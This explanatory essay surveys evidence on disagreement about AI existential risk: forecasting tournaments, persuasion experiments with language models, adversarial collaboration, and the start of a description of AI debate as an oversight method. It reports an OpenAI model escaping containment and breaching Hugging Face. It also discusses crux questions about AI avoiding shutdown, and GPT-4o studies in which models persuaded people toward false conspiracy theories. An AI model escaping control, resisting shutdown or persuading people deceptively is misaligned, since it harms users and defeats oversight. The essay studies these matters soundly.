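| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

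This is roughly what Bayes' rule predicts, since an argument familiar to an expert may be new evidence to a newcomer. Estimates didn't differ significantly with familiarity before the event. The difference appeared only afterwards, so the newcomers weren't simply catching up with the experts.

But newcomers may also be easier to sway with a bad argument. Their confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares found that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and took this as a sign that these people had updated their beliefs and felt clearer about them. A fluent speaker who was wrong could have the same effect. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though the survey was anonymous. Nobody checked whether the changes lasted.

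The ten people in the expert row rated their own expertise, and the result depends on two people, so it doesn't show that the talk backfired with experts. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, which is possible but hard to test with so few experts.

Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and no skeptic argued the other side on stage. The audience also seems to have included few skeptics. Its median estimate before the talk was between 40% and 60%, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5%. The study is therefore decent evidence that a talk can move interested newcomers who already think the risk is substantial, but it provides little evidence about whether the same talk would move a skeptic who put the risk at 0.12%, especially one who had already spent 80 hours on the arguments.

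### What do the two sides disagree about?

Speakers in public debates often seem to talk past each other. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) tested this on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to 2026. Many of the guests had discussed AI, though most had never debated each other.

Koçak and colleagues used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort them into claims about present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and value judgments. They then formed 9,182 pairs, each matching an optimistic argument about existential risk with a pessimistic one from another guest. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs, so guests usually did disagree about the same thing on this subject. For AI's effects on human relationships, the figure was 26%.

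For each contradictory pair, the models looked for root disagreements, meaning those that wouldn't disappear if the pair settled some other disagreement first. Koçak and colleagues compared the types of root disagreement with how common each type of premise was in the arguments:

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
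| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgment | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The few remaining disagreements were about definitions. The guests often talked about present facts but seldom disagreed about them, and they disagreed even less about values. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They differ over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and over whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure by one of them.

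The method might miss disagreements about values because people rarely state their values. In 76% of the arguments, the models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker had left out, and they supplied more than 40% of the value judgments. If they tended to fill the gaps with values that everyone shares, the study would understate moral conflict. Koçak and colleagues reply that the Forecasting Research Institute's project reached a similar conclusion after months of direct discussion, which gave participants plenty of opportunity to reveal hidden values. Their method also found proportionally more disagreement about values in the debate over AI companions, although that sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Both points are reassuring, but the guests on a podcast about science and technology may still have more similar values than members of the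 public do.

Koçak and colleagues are hopeful about what follows, because people can update forecasts as evidence comes in and test causal claims, whereas they would have to negotiate over values. I think this is too optimistic for existential risk. People can forecast whether safety measures will keep up with AI, but the decisive evidence may not arrive until somebody has built a dangerous system. The participants in the 2023 project found no question resolving by 2030 whose answer would bring their views much closer. The percentages also don't show which premises are cruxes, because two people can disagree about a premise even if changing their minds about it wouldn't change either person's overall estimate.

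The study succeeds better at its other aim, helping onlookers. LeCun says that countermeasures have always followed new technologies, and Yampolskiy says that there is no second chance after extinction. A listener who hears both can see that the question is whether the old pattern would apply to AI, and can work on that question even if neither man changes his mind.

### A joint statement by opponents

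In November 2025, two groups with very different expectations about AI published a list of things they agreed on. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon far surpass people. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, and expected its effects to spread over decades.

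The *AI 2027* and "AI as normal technology" sides had already argued in debates and in writing. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, mentions three one-to-one debates between members of the two groups and then disputes six of Kapoor and Narayanan's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy. Kapoor and Narayanan's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views.

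The joint statement came from a different kind of meeting, a two-day workshop that CSET hosted in July 2025. Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini later drafted a statement from his conversations with both groups, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied it represented their views. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists 11 points of agreement.

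Both sides made substantial concessions. The *AI 2027* team accepted that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived. The statement defines strong AGI roughly as a system that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Kapoor and Narayanan said more clearly than most participants in public debates what would show that they were wrong. They accepted that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if anyone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

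The two groups also agreed on a good deal of policy without first settling their main disagreement. They want independent audits of advanced AI, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also think that AI shouldn't have autonomous control over critical systems, and that a secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous.

That disagreement remained. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033, while Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The first three had given earlier medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031 when they published *AI 2027*, but they attributed the change to events and a better forecasting model, not to anything their opponents had said.

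If both groups expect the same things over the next few years, and those things happen, nobody will learn much about which group is right. The superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament were in a similar position.

The two groups could also be wrong where they agreed. Both expected that AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By March 2026, Kestin and Soares could already cite new contributions by AI to theoretical physics. Those contributions make the shared forecast look less certain, though they don't show that AI can make discoveries without people.

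The two sides said they were working together on measurements that would show early which side's predicted future was arriving. One of the first readers to comment asked what each side would have to see in the next two or three years to change its mind.

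## Have events moved people where argument did not?

People who stop arguing can wait for better evidence. Since the skeptics and the concerned researchers first compared forecasts in 2022, AI systems have done several things that skilled forecasters thought very unlikely. These events have changed many people's minds about how fast AI is improving, but they are much weaker evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

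### The first scores

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

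| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score AI reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score AI reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score AI reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

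Suppose an onlooker had trusted the two groups equally on AI. If the four results were independent, the onlooker could multiply the ratios between the groups' probabilities and conclude that the evidence favoured the experts by about 65 to 1. But language models improving faster than expected could explain all four results. Counting them as one event gives a ratio of only about 2.5 to 1. The right ratio is somewhere in between, probably closer to 2.5 to 1.

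The experts did worse on climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, about twice what superforecasters expected, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

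Individual forecasters of either kind failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Expecting little change is usually a good habit, but the superforecasters were wrong to apply it to AI.

### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance at under 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A prediction market on the question resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and Christiano confirmed the result.

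Christiano had written in advance that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Those updates correspond to likelihood ratios of 2 and about 2.3. An onlooker who had trusted both men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, because Yudkowsky gave the outcome twice the probability. If no AI had won gold, the onlooker should have trusted Christiano only 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky. Christiano was right to warn that such updates were "slow going". Yudkowsky would have to win eight independent bets like this one before the onlooker trusted him more than 200 times as much as Christiano.

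Even the factor of 2 may be too large. Commenters objected that neither man had thought very hard about the olympiad, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update less. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Christiano had separately estimated a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither company's model solved it in 2025.

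The bet was also a poor test of their main disagreement, which was about takeoff, as Christiano said at the time. When the result came in, one reader admitted to having lost track of what had produced the disagreement. People who plan to wait for evidence should write down what they expect and why that evidence matters.

### The record by late 2026

The institute now asks a standing panel for forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the panel's 339 experts. Narayanan, who expects AI to behave like a normal technology, co-wrote the paper, so people on different sides of the argument have helped track the forecasts.

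The panel's median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous open questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though more than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had given a median date of about 2054 for such a result. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that it would happen that year.

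Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, that AI experts had done better, and that the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. For instance, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly claim that as a success for their side.

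Not everyone accepts that forecasters are especially bad at predicting AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecasts for that year were mostly close. Respondents expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7%. Their only large underestimate was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they were 20 percentage points too low. A year later AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath, where Todd had expected 32%. The survey respondents were forecasting much less far ahead than Todd, which probably made their task easier.

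### Whose minds changed?

Todd did change his mind, for specific reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that a benchmark score tends to rise by a constant factor early on, so going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

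The institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* found that both the experts and the superforecasters on the panel also raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to spring 2026. Eight weeks of discussion in 2023 had not produced such a consistent shift, although the panel was answering a different question from the one discussed then.

Christiano has become more worried about the danger itself. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported in September that Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The change fits the direction of the updates he had promised in 2022, but the olympiad may not have caused it.

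Neither man started as a skeptic. Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, and Christiano had worked on AI safety for years. Their changes of view show that events can move people who already take the subject seriously. A skeptic who went from 0.12% to 5% because of what AI did in 2026, and explained why, would be much more informative.

### Does being right about capabilities count?

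In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk. The concerned researchers might argue that people should trust them more about AI's dangers because they were closer to the truth about its abilities. The finding gives that argument little support, but it is only weak evidence against it, because most of the 38 questions weren't about AI.

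A better approach is to ask how much fast progress should raise anyone's estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey in May and June 2026 that asked panelists for the chance of an AI catastrophe in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the fast one it could by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the fast one. Both optimists and pessimists explained that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

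The same experts gave 5% without any assumption about speed, so learning that progress had been fast would roughly double their odds. If the skeptic's and the concerned researcher's odds rose by the same factor, the skeptic would go from 0.12% to about 0.25% and the researcher from 20% to about 34%. Both would be more worried, but they would be further apart in percentage points.

How far a skeptic should move depends on why they were skeptical. James, a skeptic in the 2023 project, said his view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd century or later, because powerful AI would take time to arrive, go wrong and do damage. Someone who reasons this way should take the missed forecasts seriously, because each suggests less time is left. A skeptic who mainly thinks that killing every human is very hard has learned little from a mathematical proof.

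### What each side means by catastrophe

The estimates people quoted in 2026 look very inconsistent, partly because they describe different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the panel's median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. To count as a catastrophe in the panel's survey, an event had to kill more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, within five years.

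MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* set a much lower bar for catastrophe, counting any of more than a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms, so one very expensive cyberattack could be enough. The paper's experts thought that 18 out of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The institute's panelists would not necessarily disagree. When the institute asked them about an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70%, higher than the median expert's 62%.

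Christiano's warning concerns loss of control, which could be permanent and still leave most people alive. That outcome would not count for the panel or under the definition that the skeptics and concerned researchers used in 2023. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, reports people in the industry saying that AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. An expert who puts the risk at 0.3% could agree with that claim, because it gives no probability.

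At least one of these disagreements remains when the definitions change. The institute reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. If he meant extinction, he was forecasting a narrower event than the panel was, yet his estimate is about 16 times the panel's for 2050. An ensemble of four AI models gave a 6% chance by 2050 of the same kind of catastrophe that the panel considered, with individual forecasts from 1.5% to 7.5%. AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as superforecasters do, but nobody has been able to score any forecaster, AI or human, on events like this.

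### Has anyone met the cruxes of 2023?

An impressive event that everybody predicted badly can do almost nothing to settle an argument. One of the cruxes in the 2023 project by Rosenberg and colleagues was whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving a Millennium Prize Problem or another famous open problem on a short list. The result of September 2026 appears to meet that wording, if the solution holds up and a panel agrees that AI identified the key pieces of it. But the median skeptic had said that this would not change their estimate of catastrophe, and the organisers had calculated that the answer would push a typical pair slightly further apart.

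Another crux was whether an AI system would forecast more accurately in 2030 than a team of ten superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* suggests that AI is on course to do so, though parity would not be enough and the test is still four years away. The median skeptic didn't consider this crux important either.

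The best convergent crux was whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous autonomous abilities in AI. The group would have to find all three abilities (planning self-replication, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown) in real conditions or a close simulation, and there is no clear case that this has happened.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident is alarming and bears on whether AI can escape control. But it doesn't show that a model could survive attempts to switch it off, and it isn't an evaluator's conclusion on all three points. Even a clear yes from an evaluator might not persuade everyone. James had pointed out that models might have the abilities only barely, and that the finding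 would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

The breach comes closer to meeting the conditions of a different question, one of the five most informative for skeptics. That question was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed power-seeking behaviour. Autonomous hacking is on the list of qualifying behaviours, so the breach would count if the model was expensive enough and OpenAI responded by trying to shut it down permanently. Skeptics who named this question as a crux have a reason to find out whether the breach counts, and to say whether they have changed their estimates.

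Christiano is also one of the five alignment researchers in the concerned group's most informative crux, which is whether three of them will halve their estimates by 2030. His warning makes that less likely, since three of the other four would now probably have to do it.

### The cost of waiting

The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will be a useful test of who understands the pace of AI, but still not of who is right about catastrophe.

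Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about who is right. If the concerned researcher spreads a 20% risk evenly over the years from 2023 to 2100, the chance of getting through the first three years safely is about 99.1%, compared with nearly 100% on the skeptic's estimate. Three quiet years therefore favour the skeptic's view by a factor of only about 1.01. A catastrophe would settle the question, but if it caused extinction, no one would be alive to revise their estimate.

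Waiting makes sense only if a warning is likely to come while people can still act on it. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost a hundred times as much as the precautions that would prevent it, that the precautions work only if people take them beforehand, and that there are no false alarms. A person can take the precautions now or wait for a warning. For someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening, waiting is better only if the chance of a timely warning, given that a catastrophe is coming, is above about 96%. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12%, waiting is better even with no chance of a warning, unless the catastrophe would cost more than about 830 times as much as the precautions.

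The skeptic and the researcher can therefore agree to stop arguing about the probability of catastrophe and still disagree about whether to wait. That disagreement is partly about the chance of a timely warning, a narrower subject on which they have some evidence. The panelists disagreed about it too, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before deaths reached 10% of humanity. The Hugging Face breach was a warning that came in time. A concerned researcher might reply that a more capable model would reveal less, so the warnings could stop just as the danger became serious.

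## What makes an exchange between opponents productive?

Opponents who don't want to wait for events can try to argue better. By Henderson's standard, arguing better means adding to the relevant common ground. Evidence about what helps comes from scientists who ran experiments with their opponents, and from psychologists who measured what happens when people argue with a language model about conspiracy theories or politics.

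### Scientists who worked with their opponents

American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who regretted the time he had spent on published replies and rejoinders because hardly anyone admitted an error in them. He promoted adversarial collaboration instead, in which opponents jointly design a test that could count against either side. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* lists the usual steps: the opponents identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would resolve it, gather that evidence together and publish the results whoever is right.

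Daniel Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth worked together to resolve their conflicting findings about income and happiness. Kahneman had reported in 2010 that happiness rises with income only up to somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year, while Killingsworth reported in 2021 that it keeps rising. With the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee, they found that happiness does level off, but only among the least happy 20% of people. Their earlier results had conflicted because of standard assumptions each had made in analysing the data.

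Supporters of the method chose that success story. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) tried to find out what the experience is usually like. They contacted 87 people and heard from 29, who had worked on 13 projects. About 34% said that at least one side had changed its beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated, often because the theories held under different conditions. Nearly all would do it again, though nine of them only in the right circumstances.

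The survey got no replies from people who had abandoned a collaboration. If as many projects collapsed as finished, and nobody in the collapsed ones changed their mind, the true share reporting a change would be 17% instead of 34%. The answers are also suspiciously one-sided. No respondent said the results favoured their opponent's theory over their own, while five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough. Perhaps the winners were more willing to reply, or people read mixed results in their own favour. Isch and colleagues couldn't tell, because they didn't measure anyone's beliefs before and after the collaborations.

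### A test that both sides accepted

*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) shows in detail what opponents can settle in advance. Some psychologists think conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals do, some think the two are about equally rigid, and some think people at both political extremes are the most rigid. The team included researchers who had published work supporting each view.

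The team began with 44 ways of measuring rigidity. Each adversary rated every measure independently, and the team dropped any that even one of them considered flawed or biased. The only measure left was how far people change a belief when they see evidence for it. The team then tested possible statements and sources on about 2,000 Americans to find ones that didn't favour either political side.

In the experiments, people rated the accuracy of a political statement from 0 to 100, read about university research that supported it, and rated it again. Some people, for example, judged whether the American economy does better under Democratic presidents, and others whether state economies do better under Republican governors. A moderator who had not helped design the studies analysed the data from 6,181 people.

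In the first study, liberals moved 20.4 points toward the evidence and conservatives moved 17.7. In the second, liberals moved 14.7 points and conservatives 12.8. People with more extreme views also moved slightly less than moderates. The whole team agreed on the size and direction of these tiny effects but expected people to interpret them differently. Those who think conservatives are more rigid could take encouragement from a small difference in the predicted direction, while those who expect no difference could point out how close it was to zero.

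The adversaries had chosen not to agree in advance on how large a difference would matter, because they thought any cut-off would be arbitrary. But they could have made forecasts without one. Suppose one side had predicted a gap of 8 points between liberals and conservatives and the other a gap of zero, each with a standard deviation of 3 points. A gap of 2 points would be about six times as probable under the forecast of zero as under the forecast of 8, and an onlooker could update by that factor even if neither side admitted defeat. Bowes and colleagues say that researchers, themselves included, may need to update their beliefs, but they don't report who did.

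Because everyone could veto measures, nobody could call the test rigged, but the vetoes may also have removed the measures on which the two sides' predictions differed most. Someone who still thinks conservatives are more rigid could say that the surviving measure was not sensitive enough.

A more recent collaboration did record a change of views. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, used language models to extract each side's claims, find the central disagreements and suggest experiments. People tend to overestimate the proportion of minority faces in a picture, and the two camps disagreed about whether people overestimate more when those faces belong to a minority in their own community. In two experiments, they did, and the camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged. The team didn't compare this project with an ordinary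 collaboration, so the result doesn't show that the AI helped. Clark and Tetlock, who have long advocated adversarial collaboration, worked on both this project and the one on rigidity, so much of the evidence comes from people who want the method to succeed.

### Can argument move entrenched beliefs?

Scientists in these projects had new data to respond to. Conspiracy theories are a harder test of argument, because a believer can treat any contrary evidence as part of the plot. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and kept those who were at least 50% confident in it. The language model GPT-4o then argued against the theory in a short chat.

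Average confidence fell by 10 points, from about 85 to about 75 out of 100. A Bayesian would move roughly that far on seeing evidence nearly twice as probable if the theory were false as if it were true. Confidence in other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscientific ones, fell by 5 points. People who thought they were talking to a human expert moved about as much as people who knew they were talking to an AI, which suggests that the facts mattered more than who supplied them. Boissin and colleagues measured only the immediate effect, but they describe the reductions in a similar experiment from 2024 as durable.

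The method also works when few facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments run within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A conversation with the model lowered people's belief in their own conspiracy theory by about 7 points more than a conversation about something else did, and by about 6 points more than a plain list of the known facts.

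After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence and more on urging caution and asking questions. One question was what kind of evidence would support or challenge the person's suspicions, which amounts to asking for a crux. People moved closer to suspending judgment, becoming less confident that there had been a conspiracy but trusting the official explanation no more than before.

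The evidence is mixed on whether talking to the model made people less suspicious about later events. Two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, people who had discussed it with the model had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about a second attempt. But people who had discussed Kirk's death with the model were no less suspicious than others about a mass shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later, though they scored about 3 points lower on conspiracy beliefs in general.

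These results suggest that argument can move people with entrenched beliefs. They are weaker evidence against Fogelin's view, because people who become less confident when shown relevant facts may never have been in a deep disagreement. The changes were also modest. People who started at 85 and ended at 75 still thought the conspiracy was probably real. Many believers may never have had anyone answer their particular reasons in detail, whereas the median skeptic in the 2023 AI risk project had spent 80 hours on the subject.

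### Persuaded or better informed?

A method that can talk people out of false beliefs may be just as good at talking them into some. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had GPT-4o argue either for it or against it. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100:

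| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |

About 91% of the theories were false, yet in the first two rows people moved roughly as far toward them as away from them. If someone moves 12 points toward whichever side the model takes, the shift mostly reflects which side the model was instructed to argue. People even rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them.

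The truth had some advantage. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against a theory, but only 7% did when it argued for one. After the researchers revealed the deception and had the model correct its false claims, people also believed the theory less than they had at the start. Those conditions were very favourable to correction, though, because opponents seldom admit to lying.

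*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between persuasion and accuracy on British political issues. The study matched AI systems against elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. The debaters shifted people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more. That advantage disappeared when the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a person.

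The AI seems to have won by making more claims. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. A skeptic who feels persuaded and well informed after talking with a fluent opponent therefore has reason to check a few of the claims before changing a forecast.

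When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. Earlier studies had followed people for only one or two months. A survey taken as people leave a debate may therefore be a poor guide to what they will think the following year.

People seem to change their views most when they sit down to discuss a question openly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had shifted by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation. The hidden arguments may have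 had little effect because the subject didn't come up often enough. A large shift on a contested policy also doesn't show that people got closer to the truth.

Questions with known answers make a better test. *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people's inaccurate predictions* reports that people with inaccurate predictions did better after talking to a model that disagreed with them. But almost any push in the right direction helps someone who is badly wrong, so it matters just as much whether a disagreeing partner would make good predictions worse.

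### Which practices help?

Of the practices that opponents could adopt, insisting on accurate claims has the most experimental support. Telling GPT-4o to argue accurately made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly less effective at refuting them. The comparison isn't perfect, since Costello, Pelrine and colleagues recruited the groups separately, and human opponents may not follow such an instruction as well as a model does. Still, two people could list their factual claims and agree to withdraw any that a third person finds to be wrong.

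Being open about one's aims also matters. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people who saw a chatbot's instructions to persuade them were less persuaded on all 60 issues tested, whereas merely labelling it as an AI had little effect. Disclosing one's aims protects people from a misleading advocate but might also make them discount a good argument.

It is a bad sign when one side stops objecting. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people who thought their partner was an AI argued back less, because they saw little chance of changing its mind. As a result, they were persuaded more. Boissin and colleagues found no such difference with conspiracy theories. One possible reason is that Tomaino's participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, where facts count for less.

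Many people recommend restating an opponent's view until the opponent is satisfied with it. The nearest experimental evidence comes from *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, in which an AI assistant suggested ways to reword messages in divisive political conversations. The suggestions improved the conversations and made people more willing to let opposing views be heard, but these results concern how people treat each other, not whether their beliefs become more accurate. Participants in the 2023 AI risk project summarised each other's views in their calls, and their forecasts hardly changed. Restatement is still worth the few minutes it takes, because it can reveal that two people are using a word differently.

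The case for a neutral arbiter rests on participants' reports. Arbiters told Isch and colleagues that they had paused heated meetings, moved the two sides into separate email threads and kept busy people to their deadlines. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which. Most respondents reported little or no conflict. The arbiters may have helped prevent it, but the projects with the worst conflicts may have been the ones that collapsed.

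Participants' reports also support fixing the test in advance. One respondent contrasted agreeing beforehand on what a good project looked like with arguing afterwards about data only one side had collected. Another advised writing down "predictions, beliefs, conditional beliefs". Without such a record, each side can claim that the result supports its view, as the rigidity project shows.

Narrowing the question worked well for Kahneman and Killingsworth, who turned a general dispute about money and happiness into one about which people stop getting happier as their income rises. A few successes of this kind don't show how often it works. The conspiracy experiments offer uncertain further support, although the model answered each person's own version of the theory. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that tailored messages and interactive conversations persuaded people little more than a single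 generic message did. The conversations about Trump and Kirk did better than a list of facts, but nobody had written the list to persuade, so it is unclear how much of their success came from addressing people's particular reasons.

Opponents might also do better if neither has a side to defend. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 900 people a side and had them debate another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. People tended to move toward the side they had to defend, except when GPT-4 had personal information about them and could adapt its arguments. Even then, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage over human opponents on topics where opinions were strongest. The study didn't include a cooperative format, so it doesn't show whether one would have worked better. A debate that hardens the debaters' views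 may still help someone who only listens.

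## How is debate between AI systems meant to help a human judge?

People often train an AI system by rating its answers, which works only if they can tell good answers from bad ones. When a question is too hard for people to rate the answers reliably, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests having two AI systems argue about it in front of a human judge to inform the judge.

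Each system sees the question and gives an answer. The two then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and training reinforces whatever wins. Neither system has to defend a falsehood, because both may give the same answer. After training, people can ask a question and skip the debate. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

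Irving and colleagues give the example of someone choosing a holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind. It never covers everything relevant to the choice, because each reply attacks the weakest point in the one before. A system loses if it gives up on Alaska and proposes Hawaii, since Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

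### From a large claim to a small one

Counting prime numbers shows how a dispute can narrow to something the judge can check. Suppose one system, the claimant, says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. It must divide the range in half and say how many primes are in each half. The other system, the challenger, picks the half whose count it thinks is wrong, and they repeat the process on that half.

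| Range in dispute | Claimant's count | Claimant's division | Half the challenger disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
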